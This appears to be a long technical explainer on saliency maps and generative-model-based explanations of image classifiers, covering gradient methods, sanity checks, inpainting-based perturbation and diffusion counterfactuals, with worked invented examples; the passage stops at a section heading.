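# Explaining classifier decisions with saliency maps and generative models

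## What a saliency map shows and what it leaves out

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat or dog, benign or malignant tissue, smiling or not smiling. The network learns the task from labelled examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. Researchers have therefore built tools that try to explain single decisions afterwards. The most familiar is the saliency map, which gives each pixel (or, in a text classifier, each word) a score to indicate how much it mattered to one decision. Software usually draws the map as a heatmap over the picture. Newer tools add a generative model, which has learned to produce realistic images or text, and use it to produce either an altered picture that the classifier judges differently or a reason in words.

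For an image $x$, the network computes one number per class, the class score $S_c(x)$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c(x)=\frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_b e^{S_b(x)}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. Anyone with access to the network can also compute the gradient of a score in a single pass backwards through the network. For each colour value of each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the score would rise or fall if that value changed slightly.

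Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, built a classifier that is a convenient test case because they planted its likely mistake themselves. They trained it to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones using CelebA, a collection of face photographs labelled with 40 attributes. They added a mark resembling a copyright tag to the bottom right corner of the training photographs, so that the tag correlated with smiling. The height of the corners of the mouth determines whether a face is smiling, but the tag is easier to learn because it varies little in appearance or position. A classifier that relies on the tag has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the class in the training data but has nothing to do with the task.

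### Three ways to compute the map

The simplest map is the gradient itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from a linear classifier, in which the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of each weight tells how much its pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ their map takes the largest absolute gradient over the colour channels $r$:

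$$M_{ij}=\max_r\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijr}}\right|$$

A bright pixel is one where a small change would move the score a lot.

A pixel can matter to the decision and still have a small gradient. Once a network has plenty of evidence for a class, a little more or less may make no difference to its output, and the gradient drops towards zero where the evidence is strongest. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the one-variable function $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$. Between $x=0$ and $x=1$ its value rises from 0 to about 0.993, entirely because of $x$, yet the gradient at $x=1$ is only about 0.034.

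Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed, repairs this by looking at the whole climb. It starts from a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any evidence, typically a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual image, adding up gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

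Here $F$ is the classifier's output for the class and $i$ runs over the input values. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral. The results sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, a useful property called completeness, so the map divides up the entire difference in output between image and baseline. In the one-variable case, Integrated Gradients returns the full 0.993. For text, the same formula works on the vectors that represent words, with a vector of zeros as the baseline. However, the map depends on the baseline. Because of the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$, a pixel that already equals the baseline receives zero even if the classifier relies on it. If the lettering of the copyright tag were pure black and the baseline were a black image, the letters would not appear in the map.

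Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional network, the standard design for images when the method appeared, passes the picture through layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid showing where in the picture its pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last such layer, average the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ cells of each one to get a weight, and add the maps up with those weights:

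$$w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_kA^k\Big)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so only evidence in favour of the class remains. In a picture with a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers the cat and leaves out the dog, which many gradient-based maps fail to do. But the map is coarse. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, it was a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretched over the photograph.

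Other methods need no gradient. They cover or remove part of the image and record how far the score falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this with patches in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*.

### One number per place

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) still lists Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients among the classic heatmap methods. Yet all these maps give a number for each place in the image, and that number cannot show which property of the place mattered. This is easiest to see when every class has the same parts, as in the bird species example in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). Heatmaps usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so the maps for different species look almost identical, and a reader can only guess whether the colour, texture or shape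 of a body part determined the classification.

Saliency maps also show little or nothing about how a feature would have to change to raise or lower the classifier's score. The map of Simonyan and colleagues takes absolute values and the maximum over colour channels, which discards both the sign and the colour. Grad-CAM keeps only positive evidence. Integrated Gradients keeps the sign, but only relative to a baseline. A positive attribution on a mouth means that this mouth raised the score compared with a black image. It does not show what kind of mouth would have lowered the score.

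Selvaraju and colleagues noted that their method, Grad-CAM, could locate the cat in an image, but its blurry heatmap left it unclear why the network had predicted "tiger cat" in particular. They multiplied the heatmap by a sharper one from Guided Backpropagation, a method that computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. The combined map, called Guided Grad-CAM, highlighted stripes, pointy ears and eyes, which seemed to show which properties mattered.

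### Scrambling the weights

Two years later, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) cast doubt on that answer in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by testing whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned at all. Their parameter-randomisation test computes a map for a trained network, replaces the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and computes the map again. It repeats this layer by layer towards the input until no learned weights remain. A map that reflects the learned weights must change during this process. They ran the test in 17 steps on a large network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and also ran it on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

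Randomizing the network changed the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, but hardly changed those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, even when every layer was randomized. The stripes on the tiger cat may therefore come more from the photograph than from the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no classifier, produces very similar pictures. The results for Integrated Gradients were mixed. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because the formula multiplies by the input image. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once, and the rank correlation between old and new maps, with signs included, fell to zero.

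Later work has narrowed what one can conclude from such results. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounded the test. If an image contains a single centred object, a trained and a random network may both respond to that object, so similar maps are not evidence against the method. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which only part of the image determines the label. In one, each input joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided Backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one.

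Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise a different objection. They accept the test as a yes-or-no check on whether randomisation affects the explanation, but not as a way to rank methods. Random noise maps score very well because no two resemble each other. Scrambling the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, no weights above them can make it matter, so a good map should still leave it dark, even though this similarity lowers its score. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured the drop in the classifier's output, Guided Backpropagation beat both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

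Researchers now treat the randomisation test roughly this way. Sarpong and Commey call it necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary diagnostic. *Playing the network backward* (2026) also uses it but, citing Binder and colleagues, omits the image-similarity score that Adebayo and colleagues used. After randomising the final layer, *FedXCrop* (2026), on recognising crop diseases, reports a correlation with the original map of 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. It concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails. That seems a little harsh, because most of the network was still intact at that stage and the correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 once the randomisation reached earlier layers.

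### Faithfulness and plausibility

The dispute rests on a distinction that Sarpong and Commey trace to the language researchers Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what the classifier uses, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a person. An explanation can have either quality without the other. If the smile classifier has learned the tag in the bottom right corner, a heatmap centred on the mouth would look sensible but be wrong, and the correct heatmap, centred on the tag, would look like a malfunction. Scoring heatmaps against outlines that people have drawn around the object would favour the wrong heatmap. User studies measure a third property, how well people can use a map.

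Faithfulness is hard to measure directly because a real classifier's reasons are unknown. A planted shortcut provides a known reason, as long as researchers check that the classifier relies on it. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar protocol for text classifiers, in which researchers insert artificial cue words into the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on them, and only then test whether a saliency method ranks those words near the top.

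### One decision, explained three ways

Take a photograph of an unsmiling woman with a tag in the corner, which the classifier labels "smiling" because of the tag. As an illustration, with invented outputs, a correct explanation could take these forms:

- As a heatmap: a bright spot over the bottom right corner, and darkness over the face.
- As a counterfactual: the same photograph with the tag gone and the face untouched, which the classifier labels "not smiling".
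- As a sentence: "The classifier answered 'smiling' because of the copyright tag in the bottom right corner; it ignored the mouth."

The heatmap does nearly as well as the other explanations in this example, because the tag is alone in its corner and its location is enough to identify it. If the bright spot were on the mouth, a reader would not know whether the classifier responds to raised corners, visible teeth or lipstick. An altered picture could show which. The written sentence is the easiest explanation to read but also the easiest to get wrong, because a language model can write it fluently without using any information from the classifier.

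### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

A counterfactual is an altered version of the input, changed as little as possible, that the classifier puts in a different class. Bender and colleagues write the search for one as an optimisation problem. Let $f(x)$ be positive when the classifier answers "smiling" and negative when it does not. For a photograph labelled "smiling", the task is

$$\min_{\tilde x}\; d(x,\tilde x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\tilde x)<0\ \text{ and }\ \tilde x\in\mathcal M$$

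where $d$ measures the distance between the original $x$ and the altered image $\tilde x$, and $\mathcal M$ is the set of realistic images. The distance keeps the woman the same woman. Without it any unsmiling stranger would do, and the comparison would teach nothing about which difference counted.

The realism condition matters even more. Without it, the nearest image across the boundary is usually an adversarial example, an input altered in ways that mean nothing to a person but still change the classifier's decision. Thousands of pixels shift imperceptibly, each in the direction that the gradient indicates, and the classifier's answer changes from "smiling" to "not smiling" even though the tag and the face look the same. Such an image does not explain why the classifier originally answered "smiling".

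Realism alone does not rule this out. Bender and colleagues warn that a classifier's output can have small accidental dips even among realistic images, and that a search for the smallest change that flips the decision will tend to find them. They also doubt that the smallest change is always the best one. For a face already on the border between smiling and serious, a clear change to the mouth explains more than a faint mixture of unrelated changes with the same effect.

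### Adding and removing noise

Nobody can write down the set of realistic images, so a generative model has to stand in for it. Many recent methods use a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step. To train one, engineers take a real photograph $x_0$ and blend it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar a_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step $t$ increases, so the image is grainy at early steps and pure static at the last. A network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict the noise. To generate a new photograph, the program starts with static and removes a little of the noise that the network estimates at each step. To alter an existing photograph, it adds noise only part of the way and then removes it. This preserves the broad layout, while the model fills in new detail that resembles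 its training images. Bender and colleagues also send the classifier's gradient back through these denoising steps, which suppresses much of the part of the gradient that would lead to unrealistic changes. Realistic here means similar to the training photographs, so a diffusion model trained on photographs without copyright tags would have trouble drawing one.

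## Using generated fill-ins to compute a better saliency map

Saliency methods that work by covering part of the image have a simple logic. Sarpong and Commey write the value of a patch $p$ as

$$\phi_p=f(x)-f\big(\mathcal P_p(x)\big)$$

where $f$ is the classifier's output for the class and $\mathcal P_p(x)$ is the image after something else has taken the place of the patch. The difficulty is what that something should be. Nobody can lift an object out of a finished photograph and see what was behind it, so the usual software greys the patch out, blurs it or fills it with random noise. The result looks like nothing in the classifier's training data, and the fall in the score then mixes the loss of evidence with the strangeness of the picture.

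*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) shows how badly this can mislead, using a photograph of a freight car. The classifier gave the correct class a probability of 0.832. Greying out part of the car lowered it to 0.391, but greying out pieces of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. Judged by these drops, the background would matter more than the car. In a larger sample of partly greyed images, the classifier's top answer was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom) about a fifth of the time, whatever the photograph showed. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) gives similar examples in which altering pixels at random changed the prediction even though most of the content stayed visible.

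Blurring tends to have the opposite problem, because it leaves evidence behind. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 bird photographs and filled the hole in different ways. A classifier that had recognised 92.3% of the originals still recognised 26.4% after blurring and 13.3% after greying out, because the outline of the bird remained. Random noise reduced this to 4.4% but made the picture look very odd. There seems to be a general trade-off between removing evidence and keeping the image realistic. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information common replacements remove and how far they move the image from the kind the classifier was trained on. The replacements that did better on one measure did worse on the other.

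### Averaging over what might have been there

One solution is to estimate what the classifier would predict if the patch were hidden and could contain anything plausible. Sarpong and Commey credit an early version to Zintgraf and colleagues, who averaged the prediction over likely contents of a patch given the rest of the image. This requires a model of which contents are likely. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) takes its model from research on inpainting, in which a generative model fills a removed part of an image with content that fits the rest. The paper's method is called FIDO, for "fill in the dropout region".

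Let $x_r$ be the pixels in the removed region and $x_{\setminus r}$ all the others. The generative model supplies a distribution $p_G$ over fill-ins, and the quantity of interest is the classifier's average answer:

$$p(c\mid x_{\setminus r})=\mathbb E_{x_r\sim p_G(x_r\mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[\,p(c\mid x_{\setminus r},x_r)\,\big]$$

In practice the program draws some fill-ins, runs the classifier on each completed image and takes the mean. Suppose the smile classifier gives the unsmiling woman with the tag in the corner a probability of 0.90 for "smiling". The numbers in this table are invented:

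| Region removed | Grey patch | Fill-in 1 | Fill-in 2 | Fill-in 3 | Fill-in 4 | Mean of fill-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner with the tag | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Mouth | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

This classifier ignores mouths, but with grey patches the mouth appears to matter half as much as the tag (a drop of 0.35 against 0.70). Averaging over fill-ins brings the drop for the mouth to zero. The drop for the corner, 0.65, is slightly too low because the generative model happened to draw a new tag in the fourth fill-in. Without that fill-in, the drop would have been 0.80.

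### Searching for the region

The average values one region at a time, and an image of $U$ pixels has $2^U$ possible regions. FIDO searches among them with gradients. It gives every pixel a probability $\theta_u$ and draws a random mask $z$ in which $z_u=1$ means "keep this pixel" and $z_u=0$ means "replace it". The completed image is

$$\varphi(x,z)=z\odot x+(1-z)\odot\hat x,\qquad \hat x\sim p_G(\hat x\mid\text{kept pixels})$$

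where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The score is the log-odds of the class, $s_c=\log p_c-\log(1-p_c)$. Chang and colleagues took two objectives from earlier work by Dabkowski and Gal. One looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the decision, the other for the smallest region that is enough to support it:

$$L_{\text{deletion}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z,\hat x}\big[\,s_c(\varphi(x,z))+\lambda\|1-z\|_1\,\big]$$

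$$L_{\text{support}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z,\hat x}\big[-s_c(\varphi(x,z))+\lambda\|z\|_1\,\big]$$

The program minimises either the deletion objective or the support objective. The term $\|1-z\|_1$ counts the replaced pixels, $\|z\|_1$ counts the kept ones, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty per pixel. Chang and colleagues print these two terms the other way round, which does not fit their definition of the mask. The saliency map shows each pixel's probability of being replaced under the deletion objective, or of being kept under the support objective.

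In the invented example, suppose each removed region adds a penalty of 0.2 to the loss. Removing the corner gives an average log-odds of −1.45 and so a loss of −1.25, while removing the mouth gives a loss of 2.41. If the mouth contributes nothing, removing both would leave the log-odds at −1.45, but the penalty would double to 0.4 and the loss would rise to −1.05. The search therefore removes only the corner.

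For each photograph, FIDO starts with all probabilities at 0.5 and processes 300 batches of masks. For each batch, it fills in the dropped pixels, queries the classifier and adjusts $\theta$ along an approximate gradient. To suppress speckle, it works on a 56 by 56 grid, which it later enlarges, and penalises differences between neighbouring cells. Each image took about a minute on one GPU. With fewer than four masks per batch, the gradient was too noisy and the maps were poor.

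Chang and colleagues preferred the support objective. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a search that only has to lower one class's probability can do so by raising any of the 999 others, and it tends to find the meaningless weaknesses that adversarial examples exploit. The support objective requires raising the probability of one particular class, which is harder to do by accident.

Chang and colleagues tested the maps on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. To compute one measure, the saliency metric, they cropped the smallest rectangle around the highlighted pixels, enlarged it and measured the classifier's confidence relative to the size of the crop. Lower scores are better. FIDO scored −0.021, against 0.433 for Grad-CAM and 0.766 for FIDO with blurring in place of the generative model. However, FIDO did badly at locating the object. A box around its highlighted pixels missed the box that people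 had drawn in 57.0% of images, compared with 41.9% for Grad-CAM and 46.9% for a box that is always in the centre. They reply that a classifier may need only a small part of the object, or something beside it, and they show a fish whose map highlights the surrounding net. This is a fair defence, since comparing a map with human boxes tests whether it looks plausible to people rather than whether it reflects what the classifier used. But the saliency metric almost automatically favours small regions, and an enlarged crop is an unusual picture, so we can't tell from either measure whether the map is right.

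### An inpainter inside three older methods

Agarwal and Nguyen designed a cleaner comparison by keeping existing methods unchanged as far as possible, except for what fills the removed region. They used DeepFill, the same inpainter as FIDO. The simplest of these methods slides a grey square of 29 by 29 pixels across the image and records the drop in probability at each position. LIME divides the image into about 50 superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and greys out random combinations of them 1,000 times. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels were visible, and uses the model's coefficients as the saliency map. Meaningful Perturbation uses gradients to learn a mask over the smallest region that, when blurred, destroys the classification.

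In preliminary trials the inpainter did not improve Meaningful Perturbation, so Agarwal and Nguyen added it to a simplified version they built, which grows the mask two pixels at a time until the class probability falls to chance. They ran all their tests on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes. The localisation error is the share of images in which the box derived from the map misses the box around the object. The deletion score tracks the class probability as a program blanks out pixels, starting with the highest-ranked. Lower values are better on both measures.

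| Method | Localisation error, ImageNet | Deletion score, ImageNet | Deletion score, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch: grey → inpainted | 41.9% → 38.95% | 0.200 → 0.177 | 0.256 → 0.194 |
| LIME: grey → inpainted | 28.05% → 26.55% | 0.136 → 0.117 | 0.192 → 0.158 |
| Simplified Meaningful Perturbation: blurred → inpainted | 24.4% → 24.03% | 0.153 → 0.131 | 0.198 → 0.187 |

The improvement is consistent but mostly modest. The original Meaningful Perturbation had a localisation error of 29.35%, so nearly all of its gain came from the redesign and less than half a percentage point from the inpainter. Even with inpainting, the sliding patch located objects about as well as a box around the whole photograph. On the saliency metric, the inpainter helped the other two methods, but LIME's score did not change. The deletion results are more persuasive than they may look, because that test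 blanks pixels out and so does not favour maps made with an inpainter. Chang and colleagues had run their own pixel-removal test with the inpainter that FIDO uses, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured FIDO.

The gain comes from having less of the map reflect the classifier's reaction to the patch itself, as a smaller experiment shows. When a larger patch lay entirely outside the object, the class probability changed by 0.09 on average if the patch was grey, but by only 0.04 if the inpainter had filled it.

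Agarwal and Nguyen also reject FIDO's preferred objective, which is to find the smallest region that supports the classification. This objective requires the inpainter to generate the whole background from the object alone, which DeepFill was not trained to do. In photographs of birds, it spread feathers and beaks over the background. The deletion objective only requires it to continue the background over the object, which it does well. They attribute their lower localisation error (24.03%, against 27.9% for FIDO) to this difference, but the two methods also search for the mask differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective.

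### When the inpainter puts the evidence back

An inpainter fills a hole based on its surroundings, so it sometimes restores the object that was removed. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, encountered this problem when they replaced DeepFill with a stronger inpainter, LaMa, in a version of LIME that they call LILI. In one photograph, the removed superpixels covered three rose hips but left slivers of their edges, and LaMa rebuilt the rose hips almost perfectly from those slivers. In such cases, the classifier's confidence stays high, so the object appears unimportant in the saliency map. To prevent this, they widen each hole by a few pixels so that the edges are removed too.

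On 100 images, LILI achieved its best average on the saliency metric, where lower is better, when it widened the holes by three pixels. It scored −1.816, compared with −1.637 for LIME with DeepFill without widening and −1.625 for plain LIME. Widening the holes by eight pixels worsened the score to −1.692, perhaps because the larger holes extend into neighbouring superpixels.

Lindl and colleagues also checked how realistic the altered images were, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones, so lower is better. LaMa scored 6.7, filling each superpixel with its average colour scored 30.5, and DeepFill scored 56.5. DeepFill's poor score casts some doubt on the earlier work's argument that it makes the images more realistic than plain grey does. FID also fails to penalise an inpainter that puts the rose hips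 back, which gets an excellent score because the result looks just like a real photograph.

Widening the hole does not help when the evidence lies in the surroundings. Picard and colleagues consider a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the snow is removed, the inpainter fills the hole with snow again, based on the husky and the remaining snow. If the husky is removed, the inpainter replaces it with snow, which adds to the evidence. The method then misses the classifier's shortcut because the generative model has learned the same association. They also show two different masks, one scattered at random and one structured, from which a diffusion model reconstructs nearly the same picture, so the classifier's response reveals little about which mask found the important pixels. They propose a filler that ignores the photograph and is computed from the classifier so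 that the classifier's last layer receives no signal. This avoids the inpainter's learned associations, but the classifier no longer sees an ordinary picture.

Whether inpainting reveals that the classifier relies on the copyright tag depends on the inpainter's training data. An inpainter trained on clean photographs will fill the corner with wall or clothing and reveal the shortcut, but one trained on the same tagged photographs as the classifier may fill it with another tag.

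Whether inpainting makes maps more stable is unclear. Agarwal and Nguyen repeated LIME with different random samples and found that its maps were more alike with inpainting, although plain LIME was more stable for most birds and medium-sized objects. Lindl and colleagues found the reverse. On a scale where 1 means that repeated runs rank the ten most important superpixels identically, plain LIME scored 0.889, LILI 0.852 and LIME with DeepFill 0.723. The studies used different sample sizes and measures of similarity. Lindl and colleagues suspect that inpainting is less stable because the fill-in for a superpixel depends on which others are missing, whereas its average colour is always the same. This dependence can be useful when an object spans two superpixels and disappears only if both are removed, but it adds noise.

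### What diffusion models have changed

FIDO and the work of Agarwal and Nguyen used inpainters from before diffusion models became common. Newer methods mostly use diffusion, according to the survey of related work in *Activation-Deactivation* (2025). Diffusion models make better fill-ins but are much slower, and each saliency map needs many fill-ins. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, cite a figure of five days on one powerful GPU for 50,000 images from Stable Diffusion, a popular diffusion model. At that speed, almost nine seconds per image, the 1,000 fill-ins for one LIME map would take well over two hours, while LILI needs about 12 seconds in total. Lindl and colleagues chose not to use diffusion for this reason. Cohen and colleagues use Stable Diffusion only to test finished maps, which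 takes ten rounds of inpainting, whereas computing a map would take at least 300. They also had to leave out classes that the model cannot draw. Faster diffusion models will narrow the gap in speed.

Researchers who use the new generators to measure importance now mostly test a few whole objects instead of thousands of patches. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description through Counterfactual*, studied models that describe pictures in words, but the same procedure can be applied to classifiers. They used the image generator Nano Banana 2 to remove three to six objects from each of 307 scenes, one at a time, and scored each object by how much the description changed. Because there were only 1,306 altered images, they could have people check that every object was gone, which nobody could do for the intermediate images of a LIME map. They skipped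 objects that filled more than 30% of the picture, because the generator invented too much when it removed them.

Aghakishiyeva and colleagues applied the approach to a program that detects harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay in Alaska. They had Stable Diffusion paint ice or water over the seals in 44 images, and in 36 of them the program no longer detected any. They conclude that the program relies on the animal's shape, but painting over a seal also removes its texture and colour, so the experiment supports only the weaker claim that the program needs the seal to be visible. Replacing the seals with boats was more informative. Stable Diffusion produced a convincing boat in only 20 of the 44 images, but the program still reported a seal in half of those, so some property that boats and seals share must be enough to trigger a detection.

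## Generating an image that changes the classifier's decision

In the seal experiment, people decided that a boat should replace the seal, and the detection program only judged the result. A counterfactual search uses the classifier's own output to decide what to change. It can therefore turn up reasons that nobody suspected, but it also tends to run into adversarial examples, and the methods differ mainly in how they avoid them. Most follow the same procedure:

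1. Choose a target class. If there are only two classes, this is the one the classifier did not choose. Otherwise someone has to pick it.
2. Encode the photograph in a form that the generative model can change. This may be a list of numbers from which the model can redraw the picture, or the photograph itself with some noise added.
3. Change the encoded image in small steps that raise the probability of the target class. The generative model keeps the picture realistic, and a penalty keeps it close to the original.
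4. Run the real classifier on the finished picture. If the decision has not changed, push harder and start again, or record a failure.

The share of attempts that change the decision is the flip rate.

### Searching the controls of a generator

The generative adversarial network (GAN) was the leading image generator before diffusion models. It has a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. StyleGAN2, a well-known GAN, controls the image with a long list of numbers called style coordinates, many of which change only one visible property each. Lang and colleagues used this design in 2021 for StylEx, a method that looks for the coordinates that affect a classifier's decision.

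An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns to draw good faces, but nothing in its training makes it keep a separate control for whatever a particular classifier relies on. StylEx therefore includes the classifier in the training. An encoder compresses a photograph $x$ into a vector, the program appends the classifier's output $C(x)$, and the generator redraws the photograph as $x'$. The training rewards a redrawn picture that looks real and resembles the original. It also penalises any difference in the classifier's output:

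$$L_{\text{cls}}=D_{KL}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big]$$

The function $D_{KL}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the smile classifier from the earlier example relies on the copyright tag, a generator that smudges the tag incurs this penalty even though the tag covers few pixels.

A search called AttFind then tests each coordinate on a set of images that the classifier does not assign to the target class. It moves the coordinate up and down in every image and records how much the target class's score changes. It keeps the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect, sets aside the images on which that change had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest. To explain a single photograph, the program tries the coordinates that the search kept. It can show the few with the largest effects separately, or combine them one by one until the decision flips. For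 one leaf that the classifier had judged diseased, three modest changes together reversed the decision.

The separate changes make StylEx's explanations easy to understand. In a user study, people watched two animations of one coordinate and then had to pick out the same coordinate from two more animations. For a classifier of perceived age, they were right 98.3% of the time, compared with 85% for coordinates that an older method selected from an ordinary StyleGAN2. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the figures were 93.3% and 65%. But the coordinates have no names, so someone still has to look at the images and work out what is changing.

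The main drawback of StylEx is that it needs a new generator for every classifier. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) raise this objection in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, and add that nobody had shown StylEx to work on a dataset as varied as ImageNet.

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, accept this cost and tie the generator even more closely to the classifier. They argue that a method with its own image encoder can miss the boundaries that the classifier has learned. Their method, Mirror-CFE, uses the classifier as the encoder. The last layer of a typical classifier applies a linear rule to a vector of features $z$, so the boundary between two classes is flat, like a mirror. If $d(z)$ is the signed distance from this boundary and $n$ the unit vector perpendicular to it, the points on the way to the mirror image are

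$$z_k=z-2k\,d(z)\,n$$

The decision is balanced at $k=0.5$, and at $k=1$ the two classes have swapped probabilities. Chowdhury and colleagues train a generator to draw the picture for each point, which gives an animation from one class to the other. But using the classifier's features does not prevent adversarial examples. When they penalised the pixel distance from the original photograph, the generator learned to add invisible noise that flipped the decision. They had to replace the penalty with one that makes distances between pictures follow the distances between their feature vectors.

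### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model does not have to be retrained for each classifier. Engineers train it once on suitable images, and the classifier steers it only while it is generating, a technique called classifier guidance. At each step $t$, the diffusion model takes the noisy image $x_t$ and predicts the mean $\mu(x_t)$ and variance $\Sigma(x_t)$ of the slightly cleaner image that should come next. The program then draws that image at random from a normal distribution. To steer towards a class $y$, it uses Bayes' rule in this form:

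$$\nabla\log p(x_t\mid y)=\nabla\log p(x_t)+\nabla\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

The first term on the right points towards more realistic images, and the diffusion model already supplies it. The second term points towards images that the classifier is more likely to assign to class $y$. Guidance adds this term to the mean:

$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(x_t)+\Sigma(x_t)\nabla\log p(y\mid x_t),\;\Sigma(x_t)\big)$$

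On its own, this produces some realistic image of class $y$, but a counterfactual must also remain recognisably the same photograph. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced the first diffusion method for this purpose, DiME. It replaces the classifier term with the gradient of a loss $L$ that has three parts:

$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(x_t)-\Sigma(x_t)\nabla L,\;\Sigma(x_t)\big)$$

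$$L=\lambda_c L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_p L_{\text{perc}}+\lambda_1\|x_t-x\|_1$$

The class loss $L_{\text{class}}$ falls as the probability of the target class rises. The perceptual loss $L_{\text{perc}}$ compares a neural network's internal features for the altered image and the original photograph $x$, so it is more sensitive to changes in what the picture shows than to small shifts in pixel values. The last term adds up the pixel differences between the two images. DiME sets $\lambda_p$ to 30 and $\lambda_1$ to 0.05, and starts with $\lambda_c$ at 8. If the finished picture does not flip the decision, DiME starts again with $\lambda_c$ at 10 and, if that also fails, at 15. It adds only 60 of the 200 steps of noise, which preserves the photograph's layout.

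### Why noisy images mislead the classifier

The formula for guidance contains $p(y\mid x_t)$, the classifier's output for a noisy image. An ordinary classifier is trained only on clean photographs, so its output for a noisy image is unreliable, and the gradient of that output can point in a meaningless direction. Dhariwal and Nichol, whose version of guidance Jeanneret and colleagues adapted, avoided this problem by training a separate classifier on noisy images. This works well for generating images, but the result would explain the separate classifier rather than the one we want to explain.

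DiME instead produces a clean picture at every step. It takes the current noisy image, runs the ordinary denoising process to the end without guidance, and passes the result $\hat x$ to the classifier. It then needs to know how a change in the noisy image would affect the loss. The exact answer would require sending the gradient back through every denoising step, which takes too much memory. DiME uses a shortcut. Adding noise multiplies the clean image by $\sqrt{\bar a_t}$, so if the noise stays fixed, the gradient only has to be rescaled:

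$$\nabla_{x_t}L\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar a_t}}\nabla_{\hat x}L$$

This nested denoising is slow because 60 guided steps also require inner runs of 59 steps, 58 steps and so on, about 1,800 steps in all. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) timed DiME on 1,000 face photographs of 128 by 128 pixels. It took 12 hours and 10 minutes on one GPU, or about 44 seconds per face.

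### Estimating the clean image in one step

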